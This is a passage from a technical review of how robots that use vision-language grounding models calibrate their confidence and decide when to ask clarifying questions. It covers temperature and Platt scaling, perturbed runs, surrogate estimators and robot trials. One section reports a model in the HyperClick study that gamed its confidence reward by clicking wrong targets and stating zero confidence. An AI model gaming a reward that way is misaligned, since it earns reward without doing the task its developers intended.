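| None | 70% | 70% | 59% |
| Randomly swapped expressions | 14% | 42% | 88% |
| Absent categories | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Edited relations | 0.3% | 1% | 21% |
| Mixed | 2% | 12% | 62% |

The main results match those for randomly swapped expressions. The mixed examples led to far fewer false acceptances, but a robot using that version would report 38% of the objects in front of it as missing.

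Ma also tuned the thresholds separately for each version on POPE. Half of POPE's objects were present, but with the thresholds chosen earlier for grounding, the system accepted only 23% of all the objects, so it missed at least 54% of the present ones. A developer would probably have to retune the thresholds for each new kind of request.

HKVLM is also a weak grounding model. With verification, it found the right object 36% to 40% of the time, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's own box, matched to the nearest proposal, was right 84% to 90% of the time. Ma also reports 73% before verification for a version trained on 5,000 expressions, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% that the main version, trained on 24,000, reached on the same test set.

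POPE's questions also cover only kinds of object. A person may refer to "the red cup" when the only cup is blue, and Yang and colleagues note that even the more capable vision-language models struggle with such mismatches in attributes or relations.

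## Which corrections make the confidence usable?

The easiest corrections leave the grounding model unchanged and pass its confidence through a fitted function, or map. To fit the map, a developer needs labelled requests that were not used to train the model. More demanding corrections run the model several times, train it or a second network to estimate whether its answers are correct, or check how accurate it was on similar past cases.

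### Four fitted maps

In the table, c is the raw confidence, g(c) is the corrected confidence, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. For request i, yᵢ is 1 if the model chose correctly and 0 if not.

| Map | Formula | What the fit chooses | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) | T, to minimize the NLL | Can reorder requests with three or more candidates |
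| Platt scaling | g(c) = σ(αc + β) | α and β, to minimize the NLL | None if α is positive |
| Histogram binning | g(c) = share of right choices in c's bin | One value per bin | Creates ties, and can put a lower bin above a higher one |
| Isotonic regression | The g that minimizes Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(cᵢ))² and never decreases | The steps of a staircase | Creates ties |

If a system gives one separate probability per object, temperature scaling works on the log-odds instead:

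g(c) = σ( ln(c / (1 − c)) / T )

At T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. But no temperature can move a confidence across 0.5, so this version of temperature scaling can't correct a model that gives 0.7 when it is right 40% of the time. Platt scaling can, because its offset β shifts the whole curve.

In the invented test of 100 requests near the start of this report, histogram binning would replace the confidences 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90 with the accuracies of their bins, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80. The ECE on those requests would drop to zero, but this is weak evidence of good calibration on new ones. Even the 0.80 is based on only 50 requests, so it has a standard error of about 0.06.

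Isotonic regression sets its bins from the data. Suppose five requests, in order of rising confidence, turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them into one bin, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The last two requests now have a confidence of 1, based on only two right answers. With few labelled requests, the highest corrected confidences are therefore the least reliable, and they are also the ones at which the robot acts without asking.

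Zhang and colleagues tried three of these maps, all except Platt scaling, on their own confidence estimates for grounding. All three reduced the calibration error. Isotonic regression was the most consistent. The other two were less stable at mid-range confidences, where there were few cases.

### One temperature for easy and hard requests

Here is a toy set of 40 requests with four cups each. In 20 easy requests, the model puts its choice 3 logits ahead of every rival and is right 19 times. In 20 hard ones, its choice leads by 2 logits and is right 10 times. The average loss at temperature T is

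NLL = ½ [0.05 × 3/T + ln(1 + 3 exp(−3/T))] + ½ [0.5 × 2/T + ln(1 + 3 exp(−2/T))]

| T | Confidence, easy (95% right) | Confidence, hard (50% right) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.894 |
| 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.815 |
| 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.811 |
| 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.890 |

The single fitted temperature is 1.10, but the easy group needs 0.74 and the hard group 1.82. Applying 1.10 therefore moves confidence slightly closer to accuracy on the hard requests and further from it on the easy ones.

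Platt scaling does better here. With α = 18.54 and β = −13.19, it maps a raw confidence of 0.87 to 0.95 and 0.71 to 0.50. The curve is less trustworthy between and beyond those two points. For example, it maps 0.60 to 0.11, even though the toy set has no requests at that confidence.

It also succeeds only because the two groups start with different confidences. If the model gave 0.80 to easy and hard requests alike, any map that uses only the confidence would give both groups the same value, and the best such value is 0.725. A robot with a threshold of 0.65 would then act on all 40 requests and get half the hard ones wrong. More labelled data wouldn't help, because the map needs another input, such as the number of similar objects in view. This is why separate corrections worked on ScanRefer.

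### Running the model again

Repeated runs need no labelled data, only computing time. The form that takes the most computing is an ensemble of separately trained networks, which performed well on distorted pictures in Ovadia and colleagues' tests. A developer who can't retrain the model can instead give it several slightly altered copies of the picture and count how often it chooses each object. If Molmo points to the white cup in four runs out of five and the blue cup in the other, its confidence is 0.8 for the white cup and 0.2 for the blue one.

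Using several runs instead of one changes how predictions rank by confidence, often a great deal, because a model that returns a single point has no graded confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured the ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when scores better separate right from wrong predictions. For Molmo on RefCOCO's testB photographs, AUPRC rose from 41.5 with one run to 55.7 with three and 59.7 with five.

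Repetition doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model always picks the cup nearest the camera when given "the cup by the sink", its answers will agree perfectly, much as the GeoClassifier's checkpoints agreed on the wrong chair.

### Rephrased instructions

Another option is to vary the wording of the instruction while keeping the picture the same. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on models that turn a camera picture and an instruction directly into motor commands. These models write each command as a series of tokens, for example seven tokens that each control one aspect of the movement, such as wrist rotation or opening the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the first movement and treated the average as the chance that the whole task would succeed.

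For the prompt ensemble, a language model wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and the final confidence was the average over them. The robot still acted on the original wording. Each row of the table covers 500 simulated trials. The last column shows the Brier score for giving every trial in a row the same confidence, equal to the model's success rate in that row.

| Model and task set | Success rate | ECE, one wording | ECE, 20 rephrasings | Brier, 20 rephrasings | Brier, constant |
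|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Rephrasing lowered OpenVLA's ECE by roughly 25% to 40% and did little for the other three models. The constant confidence matches or beats the ensemble in nearly every row. It has the advantage of being set with the success rate already known, but even on OpenVLA's Spatial tasks, where the ECE fell to 0.05, the ensemble's confidence was evidently a poor predictor of which trials would fail.

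One possible reason is that the rephrasings often led OpenVLA to a different first movement. All six of its motion values matched those for the original wording in only 10% to 43% of comparisons, although the differences were usually small. The average therefore includes confidence about movements the robot never makes.

Zollo and Zemel also found that the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between the seven aspects of movement, so they gave each its own Platt curve and averaged the results:

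c = (1/7) Σ_d σ(α_d p_d + β_d)

where p_d is the probability of the token chosen for aspect d. Fitted on 100 trials and tested on the other 400, this reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single curve. The reason is the same as in the toy set, since the gripper opens or closes in nearly every training example and a large wrist rotation is rare.

Calibration also changed during a task, improving until about halfway through and then levelling off or getting worse. Late in a failed attempt, a model can assign high confidence to its next movement even though the bottle it was carrying has already fallen over. All of these results come from one simulated benchmark, with models fine-tuned on its tasks.

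### Predicting the model's mistakes

Most fitted maps leave the ranking almost unchanged, so they do little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers above a threshold equals the average confidence above it. A perfectly calibrated robot whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 on the requests it accepts will therefore be right on 90% of them. How well a calibrated model can separate right answers from wrong ones depends on how much its confidence reveals. One with all its confidences near 0 or 1 would separate them almost perfectly, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that calibration itself sets the limit. A better ranking needs information that the top probability leaves out.

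*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues) adds a second network that predicts whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The network receives three vectors: one for the picture, one for the name CLIP chose, and a mix of the vectors for all the possible names, weighted according to the picture. It trains on examples labelled right or wrong, with more weight on wrong answers when they are rare.

Averaged over 13 image datasets, AUROC was 0.818 for CLIP's top probability, 0.820 after temperature scaling and 0.932 for ViLU. On ImageNet, a version of ViLU given only the image scored 0.787, lower than the 0.808 for CLIP's top probability. Adding the chosen name raised ViLU's score to 0.888, and adding the alternatives as well raised it to 0.895. Adding the alternatives helped more when the list of possible captions changed from batch to batch, raising AUROC from 0.889 to 0.952. Grounding resembles this last setting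 because every scene has its own candidates.

These gains depend on training data from the same task. ViLU needed about 2.5% of the ImageNet training data to beat the top probability. When Lafon and colleagues trained it on general web captions and tested it on 12 other datasets, most of the advantage disappeared. Its false positive rate at the cut-off that gives 95% true positives averaged 68.6%, against 70.5% for the top probability (lower is better). In their reported results, ViLU did worse on four of the datasets, including car models (84.1% against 73.4%), although they say it won on all 12.

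Huang and colleagues use a small network to set a separate temperature for each picture, which can change how the pictures rank by confidence. With 16 labelled pictures per class, this raised average AUROC over six datasets from 0.779 to 0.835. ViLU reached 0.805 with the same examples, but fell slightly below plain CLIP on a set of bird photographs. On classes left out of the labelled examples, the per-picture temperatures raised AUROC only from 0.774 to 0.779.

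Both studies used whole images and didn't test the choice between objects in a scene. A failure predictor like ViLU also returns only one number, the probability that the top choice is wrong. That may be enough to decide whether to ask, but it doesn't identify the likely alternative, which could be the blue cup or the one on the shelf.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer who can retrain the grounding model can teach it to state a better confidence with each answer. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for screen grounding, where a model must click the button or icon that an instruction refers to. The paper's model, HyperClick, outputs click coordinates and a confidence between 0 and 1.

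For a click outside the target's box, the confidence it should state is 0. Inside the box, the target value depends on the distance from the centre:

C = exp( −½ [ (x − μₓ)² / σₓ² + (y − μᵧ)² / σᵧ² ] )

where (μₓ, μᵧ) is the centre of the box, and σₓ and σᵧ are a quarter of its width and height. The model earns one reward for a correct click, one for following the output format, and a third for stating a confidence ĉ close to this value:

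confidence reward = 1 − (ĉ − C)²

With the confidence reward alone, accuracy on one benchmark fell to 2.1%, because the model learned to collect the full reward by clicking in the wrong place and outputting a confidence of 0. Accuracy was 93.7% with all three rewards and 92.3% without the confidence reward.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional software, HyperClick's ECE was 0.249, while three other models had ECEs between 0.481 and 0.631. Much of that difference may come from accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the model it started from, so overconfidence would have shrunk by 21 percentage points even if the stated confidence had stayed the same.

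The paper acknowledges that the target is also not a probability of success. A click at the middle of the box's left edge presses the button about as well as any other click in the box, but its target confidence is only 0.14. A model that always hit the box, with its clicks spread evenly inside it, would have an average target of 0.36. A developer who wants to weigh the model's confidence against the burden of asking a question should instead use a target of 1 for every correct click and 0 for every incorrect one, because the model then scores best when its confidence equals its true chance of being right. That version reached 92.7% accuracy, a percentage point below the graded one.

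### Looking up similar past cases

The most elaborate correction works with a grounding model that outputs only its answer. Zhang and colleagues, who tested Molmo with perturbed pictures, built an estimator outside the model, which they call a surrogate. It requires a set of labelled cases, each with a picture, a phrase, a region, whether that region was the referent, and the model's yes or no for it. For a new request, the surrogate estimates the probability for each region in four steps.

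**1. Weigh the past cases by similarity.** Three existing networks measure how far each past case is from the new one in the wording of the phrase, in the match between words and picture, and in appearance. The case's weight is

w = exp(−10 d_text) × exp(−10 d_cross) × exp(−10 d_visual)

where each d is a cosine distance. A case with a total distance of 0.1 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a total of 0.5 has a weight of 0.007. It takes about 55 of the second kind to count as much as one of the first.

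**2. Count.** The surrogate adds up the weights of similar regions that were the referent and of those that were not. In each group, it also adds up the weights of the regions to which the model said yes. Each of the three resulting rates has a Beta distribution, which describes an unknown proportion and becomes narrower as cases accumulate. For the share of referents,

θ ~ Beta(α₀ + Σ w over referents, β₀ + Σ w over non-referents)

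The starting values α₀ and β₀ follow the proportions in the whole collection and add up to 1, so together they count as one case.

**3. Apply Bayes' rule.** Suppose the model picks the white cup. Similar past regions have a total weight of 10, with 4 for referents and 6 for others. The model said yes to referents with a weight of 3 and to others with a weight of 2. In the whole collection, 20% of regions are referents, and the model says yes to 80% of referents and 5% of the rest. Using the average of each Beta distribution,

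P(referent) = (4 + 0.2) / 11 = 0.38

P(yes | referent) = (3 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.76

P(yes | not the referent) = (2 + 0.05) / 7 = 0.29

P(referent | yes) = 0.76 × 0.38 / (0.76 × 0.38 + 0.29 × 0.62) ≈ 0.62

If the blue cup has the same neighbours but the model said no to it, the same calculation gives 0.17.

**4. Calibration.** Isotonic regression then maps the result to a calibrated probability. The paper's formulas fit this map to whether the model's yes or no was right, but the output should be the probability that the region is the referent. When the model correctly rejects a region, the first target is 1 and the second is 0, so the formulas probably contain a mistake.

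The second step also gives the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The surrogate draws many samples from the Beta distributions and computes a probability p from each. The variance of those probabilities is the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric uncertainty. If every sample gives 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric is 0.25. If half give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.16 and the aleatoric is 0.09.

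The names don't quite match their usual meanings. Aleatoric uncertainty usually means uncertainty that better training can't remove, but here the aleatoric part is high when the model often failed on many similar cases, and a better-trained model might not have failed. The probability alone can also mislead when an object is unfamiliar. With no similar cases, the white cup in the example would get 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80, which is the model's overall record. Only the epistemic part would show that this estimate is based on almost no evidence.

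### What the surrogate added

The table shows accuracy and AUPRC, in per cent, on two sets of RefCOCO photographs. Accuracy can change because the region the surrogate gives the highest probability may differ from the one the model picked.

| Model and test set | No correction | Five perturbed runs | Surrogate | Surrogate and five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, testA | 78.3 / 69.5 | 81.4 / 82.5 | 79.6 / 80.9 | 82.6 / 88.3 |
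| Molmo, testB | 67.7 / 41.5 | 68.9 / 59.7 | 70.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, testA | 82.6 / 80.0 | 83.8 / 89.9 | 83.2 / 86.0 | 84.6 / 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, testB | 77.3 / 62.2 | 78.4 / 76.6 | 78.6 / 71.6 | 80.1 / 81.8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the surrogate as consistently better than perturbed runs with a controlled amount of computation. Five perturbed runs, however, gave a higher AUPRC in all four rows. The surrogate's advantage is that it needs only one run of the large model. Using both was best in every row, so past cases and repeated runs seem to detect partly different mistakes. The uncorrected AUPRC is also easy to beat, because scores of only 1 or 0 leave most regions tied.

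Molmo's results did not change when the surrogate retrieved past cases by phrase similarity alone, because every object in a picture shares the same phrase and so gets the same past cases. Two nearly identical cups would cause a milder version of this problem. The surrogate could estimate how often the model goes wrong in such scenes, but it would do little to help identify which cup the speaker means.

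The method still worked with 3% of the labelled data, or about 1,000 images, and more data improved the ranking more than the calibration. Where the past cases come from matters more than how many there are. In the next table, each column is a source of past cases for Molmo and each row is a test set. VG3000 is a varied collection of everyday photographs.

| Test set | No past cases | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg | RoboRefIt | VG3000 |
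|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO testA | 78.3 / 69.5 | 79.6 / 80.9 | 79.5 / 77.3 | 77.5 / 69.3 | 79.2 / 74.8 |
| RefCOCO testB | 67.7 / 41.5 | 70.2 / 57.2 | 69.6 / 57.9 | 68.8 / 44.9 | 69.5 / 51.1 |
| RefCOCOg | 66.1 / 46.8 | 69.7 / 59.5 | 69.5 / 59.6 | 65.5 / 46.8 | 69.0 / 55.9 |
| RoboRefIt testA | 66.9 / 44.4 | 68.1 / 53.2 | 67.6 / 52.0 | 69.1 / 66.6 | 68.2 / 58.8 |
| RoboRefIt testB | 66.9 / 49.4 | 68.7 / 55.7 | 67.7 / 54.2 | 71.3 / 67.1 | 70.5 / 63.1 |

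The paper's table shows small drops in performance from mismatched cases, although its text says there are none. With cases from RoboRefIt, the robot benchmark, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on RefCOCO testA and 0.6 on RefCOCOg, and AUPRC didn't improve on either. Transfer in the other direction worked better, with cases from RefCOCO raising AUPRC by 6 to 9 points on both RoboRefIt sets. A varied public collection looks like the safer choice for someone with no pictures from the robot's own surroundings, because one such collection, VG3000, helped on every test set. On the robot benchmark, though, matching cases gave a higher AUPRC than VG3000.

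Zhang and colleagues also tested the surrogate with noisy inputs on a random tenth of the test data. They added grain to the pictures, blacked out parts of them, put typos in the phrases or had a language model rewrite the phrases with uncommon words. As the noise increased, the surrogate's benefit shrank and the epistemic part rose, which is the right response. But only the surrogate received the noisy inputs, while the detector's boxes and the model's answers came from the clean originals. The test therefore doesn't show whether the estimate would track the extra mistakes a grounding model makes when its own camera frame is blurred.

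## Does asking on this signal improve results?

In most trials, robots that asked questions picked the right object more often. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the confidence signal, because a robot that asks at random also gets useful answers, and few trials include one for comparison. The robots below act on groups of matching scores, beliefs learned from such scores or, in the newest trials, the surrogate from the previous section, rather than on a plain softmax probability.

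### INGRESS

*Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) presents INGRESS, a system for a robot arm that asks about one object at a time. INGRESS uses a captioning network to predict how a person would describe each object, then gives the object two scores. One measures how well the instruction's words fit that prediction, and the other measures how close the network's own caption is in meaning to the instruction.

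INGRESS applies K-means clustering to these scores to split the objects into a relevant and an irrelevant group. If several objects are relevant, it compares them in pairs to account for phrases such as "on the left", and clusters again. If more than one object remains, the arm points at each in turn and asks, for example, "do you mean this blue plastic bottle?" The speaker can answer yes or no, or give a correction such as "no, the cup on the left". After a correction, INGRESS runs again on the remaining objects with the new phrase.

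With clustering, the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but K-means always makes two groups. If the scene held only two cups and their scores differed at all, each cup would get its own group, and the robot would pick one without asking.

Shridhar and Hsu tested INGRESS's questions with 16 people in 160 trials. The experimenter gave an ambiguous instruction, the robot asked about one object, and the participant then had to direct it to a different one. INGRESS needed 1.16 questions on average, compared with 1.91 for a robot that pointed and asked "do you mean this object?" Both found the right object in every trial.

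Every instruction was ambiguous, so these trials test how to ask but not when. The comparison also favored INGRESS, because its participants could add a correction while the others could only say yes or no. Still, the wording of the questions affected the answers. About 79% of the corrections mirrored the robot's phrasing, and some participants said they wouldn't have used a description like "top left" if the robot hadn't used it first.

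### How INVIGORATE updates its beliefs

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *INVIGORATE*, extended this approach to piles of objects that hide or block one another. (Hanbo Zhang, the first author, also led the 2026 work on the surrogate.) INVIGORATE doesn't treat the grounding model's score as a probability. The researchers collected scores for objects that were the referent and for objects that were not, and estimated how common each score is in the two groups. The robot uses these estimates to update its belief b that an object is the referent:

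new b = f₁b / (f₁b + f₀(1 − b))

where f₁ is how common the observed score is among referents and f₀ how common it is among other objects. Suppose the robot's belief in the white cup is 0.30, and the cup gets a score that is four times as common among referents. The belief rises to 0.63. If the robot then moves an object out of the way, takes a second picture and gets the same score, the belief rises to 0.87.

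This second increase is too large if the two pictures show nearly the same thing. In their later work, Zhang and colleagues point out that such updates count similar views more than once and make the robot overconfident. They average the old and new estimates instead, which would leave the white cup at 0.63.

Answers have a stronger effect. After a "yes", INVIGORATE treats that object as the only referent. After a "no", it rules the object out but leaves its beliefs about the others almost unchanged. If its beliefs are 0.56 for the white cup and 0.34 for the blue one, a "no" to the white cup leaves the blue cup at 0.34, whereas rescaling the softmax raised it to 0.77. Keeping the beliefs separate lets the system account for a hidden referent, in which case the robot can clear the visible objects and look underneath.

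INVIGORATE decides whether to ask by searching up to three steps ahead. The robot loses 2 points for asking a question and 10 for a wrong grasp. If only one object fits the request, the right grasp loses no points, so a question that would settle which object is meant is worth asking when the robot's confidence is below 0.8.

### INVIGORATE's trials

Ten people each chose and described a target in ten cluttered scenes, which gave 100 test cases. In half of these cases, people chose the target after seeing the clutter, and the researchers encouraged them to make it difficult. The experimenter answered the robot's questions and removed an object by hand if a grasp failed, so the results mostly measure whether the robot identified the right object.

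INVIGORATE succeeded in 83% of cases and asked an average of 0.65 questions per case. A baseline that always chose the best match succeeded in 68%. When the researchers stopped INVIGORATE from asking, its success rate fell by about 17%, mostly because it grasped the wrong object. The resulting rate was 66% or 69%, depending on whether the 17% means percentage points or a proportion. Without questions, INVIGORATE did about as well as the baseline, even though it still combined evidence from several pictures. Asking helped INVIGORATE more than it helped *MIGU*, which gained two successful plans in 24 trials.

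A version that did not store earlier pictures and answers also had a high success rate but asked the most questions. The planner's contribution is less clear. The researchers replaced it with a simpler rule, under which the system asks when several grasps have similar expected rewards. Across 200 cases, the system asked slightly more questions and failed less often with the planner than with the rule, but the difference in total reward could be due to chance.

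No asking rule can fix errors caused by a very low score for the intended object. In one case, a person asked for the "remote" when two remote controls were on the table. The one they meant was partly hidden and scored very low, so the robot took the other one with high confidence and didn't ask.

### Limited questions on RoboRefIt

In later work, Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned beliefs with the surrogate's probabilities. They first ran simulations on RoboRefIt, in which a robot could ask a limited number of yes/no questions about the objects in a picture. The grounding model, Qwen2.5-VL, chose among marked regions.

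Two methods of choosing which objects to ask about were tested. The first ranks the objects by probability and asks about the top five in turn. The second considers each object separately and asks about it only if "yes" and "no" both have a probability above a conformal threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot would ask about the white cup (0.56) and the blue cup (0.34) but not the other two (0.08 and 0.03).

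Zhang and colleagues report that both methods beat all the alternatives at every number of questions. The top-five method improved fastest with few questions, then levelled off because it never finds a referent ranked sixth or lower.

Choosing questions by the model's stated confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random, since the model often gave several objects in a picture similar confidence. KnowNo did little better, but this version used stated confidence instead of the probabilities of answer letters. When fewer than five objects had a confidence above zero, this version filled out the set with random ones. The simulation is therefore good evidence against using stated confidence to choose questions, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate chooses better questions than a softmax would.

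### Trials on a Fetch robot

The surrogate then controlled a real Fetch robot, which followed instructions such as "pick all medical objects". The robot could ask an open question, ask about one object, grasp a target or remove an obstacle. Five scenes had scattered objects and five had stacked ones. Each scene had seven objects, which gave 70 trials per method. The surrogate's labelled cases came only from public datasets.

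For comparison, GPT-5.1 made the decisions itself, both alone and with the same detection, grounding and grasping modules as the surrogate's robot. The table shows the number of failures. A grounding failure means the method matched the instruction to the wrong object.

| What decides when to ask | What words the question | Grounding failures | Other failures | Total (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
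| Planner using the surrogate | Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Threshold on the surrogate | Qwen2.5-VL | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Threshold on the surrogate | GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 with the same perception | GPT-5.1 | 28 | 3 | 31 |

Giving GPT-5.1 the same perception didn't help, so poor detection can't explain most of its failures. It had also been instructed to ask when uncertain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it committed to objects too early.

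The planner and the simple threshold did about equally well, which suggests that looking several steps ahead added little here. The wording of the questions seems to have mattered more. With the same threshold, replacing Qwen2.5-VL's questions with GPT-5.1's reduced failures from 11 to 2. GPT-5.1 was therefore the best of these models at wording questions, but it did badly when it also had to decide whether to ask.

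The paper's significance test treats the 70 trials as independent, but they come from only ten scenes, and failures within a scene may share a cause. The gap between the surrogate and GPT-5.1 is still large enough that it is probably real. However, the trials didn't include a robot that asked for help equally often but at random, so the results don't show how much the surrogate's timing contributed. The person who answered the questions was also one of the evaluators, whom the researchers assumed to be reliable.

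### When people check the choice

A robot can also announce its choice and rely on the person to object. Poelitz and colleagues tested how well this works with 210 people, using recorded turns from their puzzle game. Each participant played the person giving instructions, read the AI's message after it placed a piece, and chose to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

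Each participant saw one of five versions. In the default version, the AI's original message often just repeated the instruction. The other versions added a precise description of the piece, added both the description and hedges (phrases expressing doubt), or kept the original message but showed the board. The last column of the table counts accepting a right placement or questioning a wrong one as a good decision. It is calculated from the acceptance rates, assuming 36% of placements were right.

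| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42% |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, hedges placed by entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| Default message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

With the default message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, and it doesn't require a confidence score. A robot that says "I'm taking the blue cup from the draining board" gives the speaker a chance to object, even if its softmax is badly calibrated.

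Hedges worked best when the researchers used the true answers to add them to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. These hedges worked about as well as showing people the board, but a robot couldn't have added them because it wouldn't know the true answers. In a more realistic version, the researchers added a hedge whenever the entropy of the model's elicited belief was above 1.34 nats, which happens on about half of the turns. This entropy barely predicts GPT-4.1's mistakes (AUROC about 0.55).

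Of the 42 hedges triggered by entropy, 29 (69%) were on wrong placements. Since about 64% of all placements were wrong, random hedges would have done nearly as well. When a hedge appeared on a correct placement, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. On wrong placements without a hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people read the lack of a hedge as confidence. Overall, people made slightly worse decisions with these hedges than with the description alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

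Questioning a placement had no consequences in this study because the recorded game didn't continue. In a real kitchen, where every objection delays the task, people might accept more mistakes.

### Wrong and repeated answers

INVIGORATE treats every answer as true. If the speaker mishears "the white cup" and says no, the robot rules out the right object for good. Suppose instead that the robot allows for a wrong answer 10% of the time. After a "no", the white cup in the kitchen example keeps a probability of

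0.1 × 0.56 / (0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.44) = 0.12

and the blue cup rises to 0.67 rather than 0.77. The robot can then return to the white cup if later evidence supports it.

An answer may also add no information. Suppose the robot asks "which cup do you mean?" and the speaker says "the cup by the sink" again. Zhang and colleagues' update treats each new phrase as independent evidence. If the four cups start out equally likely, such an update squares the softmax probabilities and rescales them, which raises the white cup from 0.56 to 0.72. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would now act because of the repetition alone.

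Repeated questions are also likely to become more annoying, but the cost rule subtracts the same amount for each one. INVIGORATE assumes that people get annoyed after three questions, which it calls a simplification. For request B, asking two yes/no questions at 0.2R each left 0.6R, which was better than acting for 0.5R. If the second question subtracted 0.4R instead, asking both would leave only 0.4R, so the robot should act.

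### Questions that are easy to answer

A question that would identify the object is of little use if the speaker can't answer it. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) try to account for this in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*. In their system, a vision-language model lists each candidate's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The system then asks about the attribute with the highest information gain (the expected drop in entropy). If several attributes tie, it picks the one that people remember best.

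In a survey of what people remember about objects, 1,200 participants looked at a picture, closed it and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. The survey covered six kinds of object, including books, drinks and cups. The task resembles asking for a cup from another room, when you can't check what is printed on it.

The system correctly identified the target 88.5% of the time on 120 scenes, and people rated its questions as easy to answer. The test measured only the first question. It also left out any object the vision-language model failed to detect, so a robot would probably do worse.

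The system treats all candidates as equally likely, so it can ask the wrong question. Suppose the white cup and the blue cup by the sink are ceramic, and the other two cups are blue glass. If all four are equally likely, material has an information gain of 0.69 nats and colour 0.56, so the system asks about material. With the softmax probabilities from the kitchen example, the gain is 0.33 for material and 0.69 for colour. Colour is the better question because the two cups the speaker most likely means are both ceramic but differ in colour.

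Ease of answering also matters only when attributes tie on information gain. A question about small print takes priority over one about colour if its information gain is slightly higher, even if few people could answer it. A developer could instead give each kind of question its own penalty c and compare the values directly.

### Looking again before asking

Some questions are unnecessary because the robot could find the answer itself. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) distinguish between information that is missing from the robot's view and information that only the speaker has. If a label is hidden, the robot can move its camera to look for it, but if a person asks for "medicine" and several kinds are in plain view, only that person can say which one they want. A vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, decides at each step whether to move the camera, ask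 a question or choose an object, without using a confidence threshold.

Liu and Yang compared this system with three others on a real robot arm, in nine scenarios with one trial per method. One picked an object immediately, while the other two could ask questions but not move the camera before choosing.

| Scenarios | Looking and asking | Asking only (each of two methods) | Picking immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
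| Target in view, details unclear (5) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Speaker's preference unclear (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Target out of view (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows how many scenarios each method resolved. In both preference scenarios, the method that picked immediately had no information about what the speaker wanted, so neither of its choices counts as resolved.

When the target was in view, asking the speaker worked as well as looking with the camera, though looking could spare the speaker a question. Looking improved the result only when the target was out of view, because the two asking methods could offer only objects that had already been seen. There were only two such scenarios, with one trial in each, so the result shows that looking can help but gives little evidence of how much.

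Moving the camera before asking can also improve the question. In one scenario, the robot did this to read the packages and could then ask about medicines by name instead of describing the boxes. In another, one of the asking-only methods failed to use the speaker's answer. The speaker had already named the medicine, but the robot repeated its question about the package's appearance and needed a "yes" before it would choose.

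The cost rule can include a second look. Suppose moving the camera costs k and settles the matter with probability v, and that the robot will otherwise ask a question at cost c. Looking first then costs k + (1 − v)c on average, compared with c for asking straight away, so the robot should look first when

k < vc

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.2R and a new view helps with probability v = 0.5, getting a new view is worthwhile when its penalty is below 0.1R. The softmax doesn't provide v, so the robot would have to estimate it separately, for example from how much of each object it can see.
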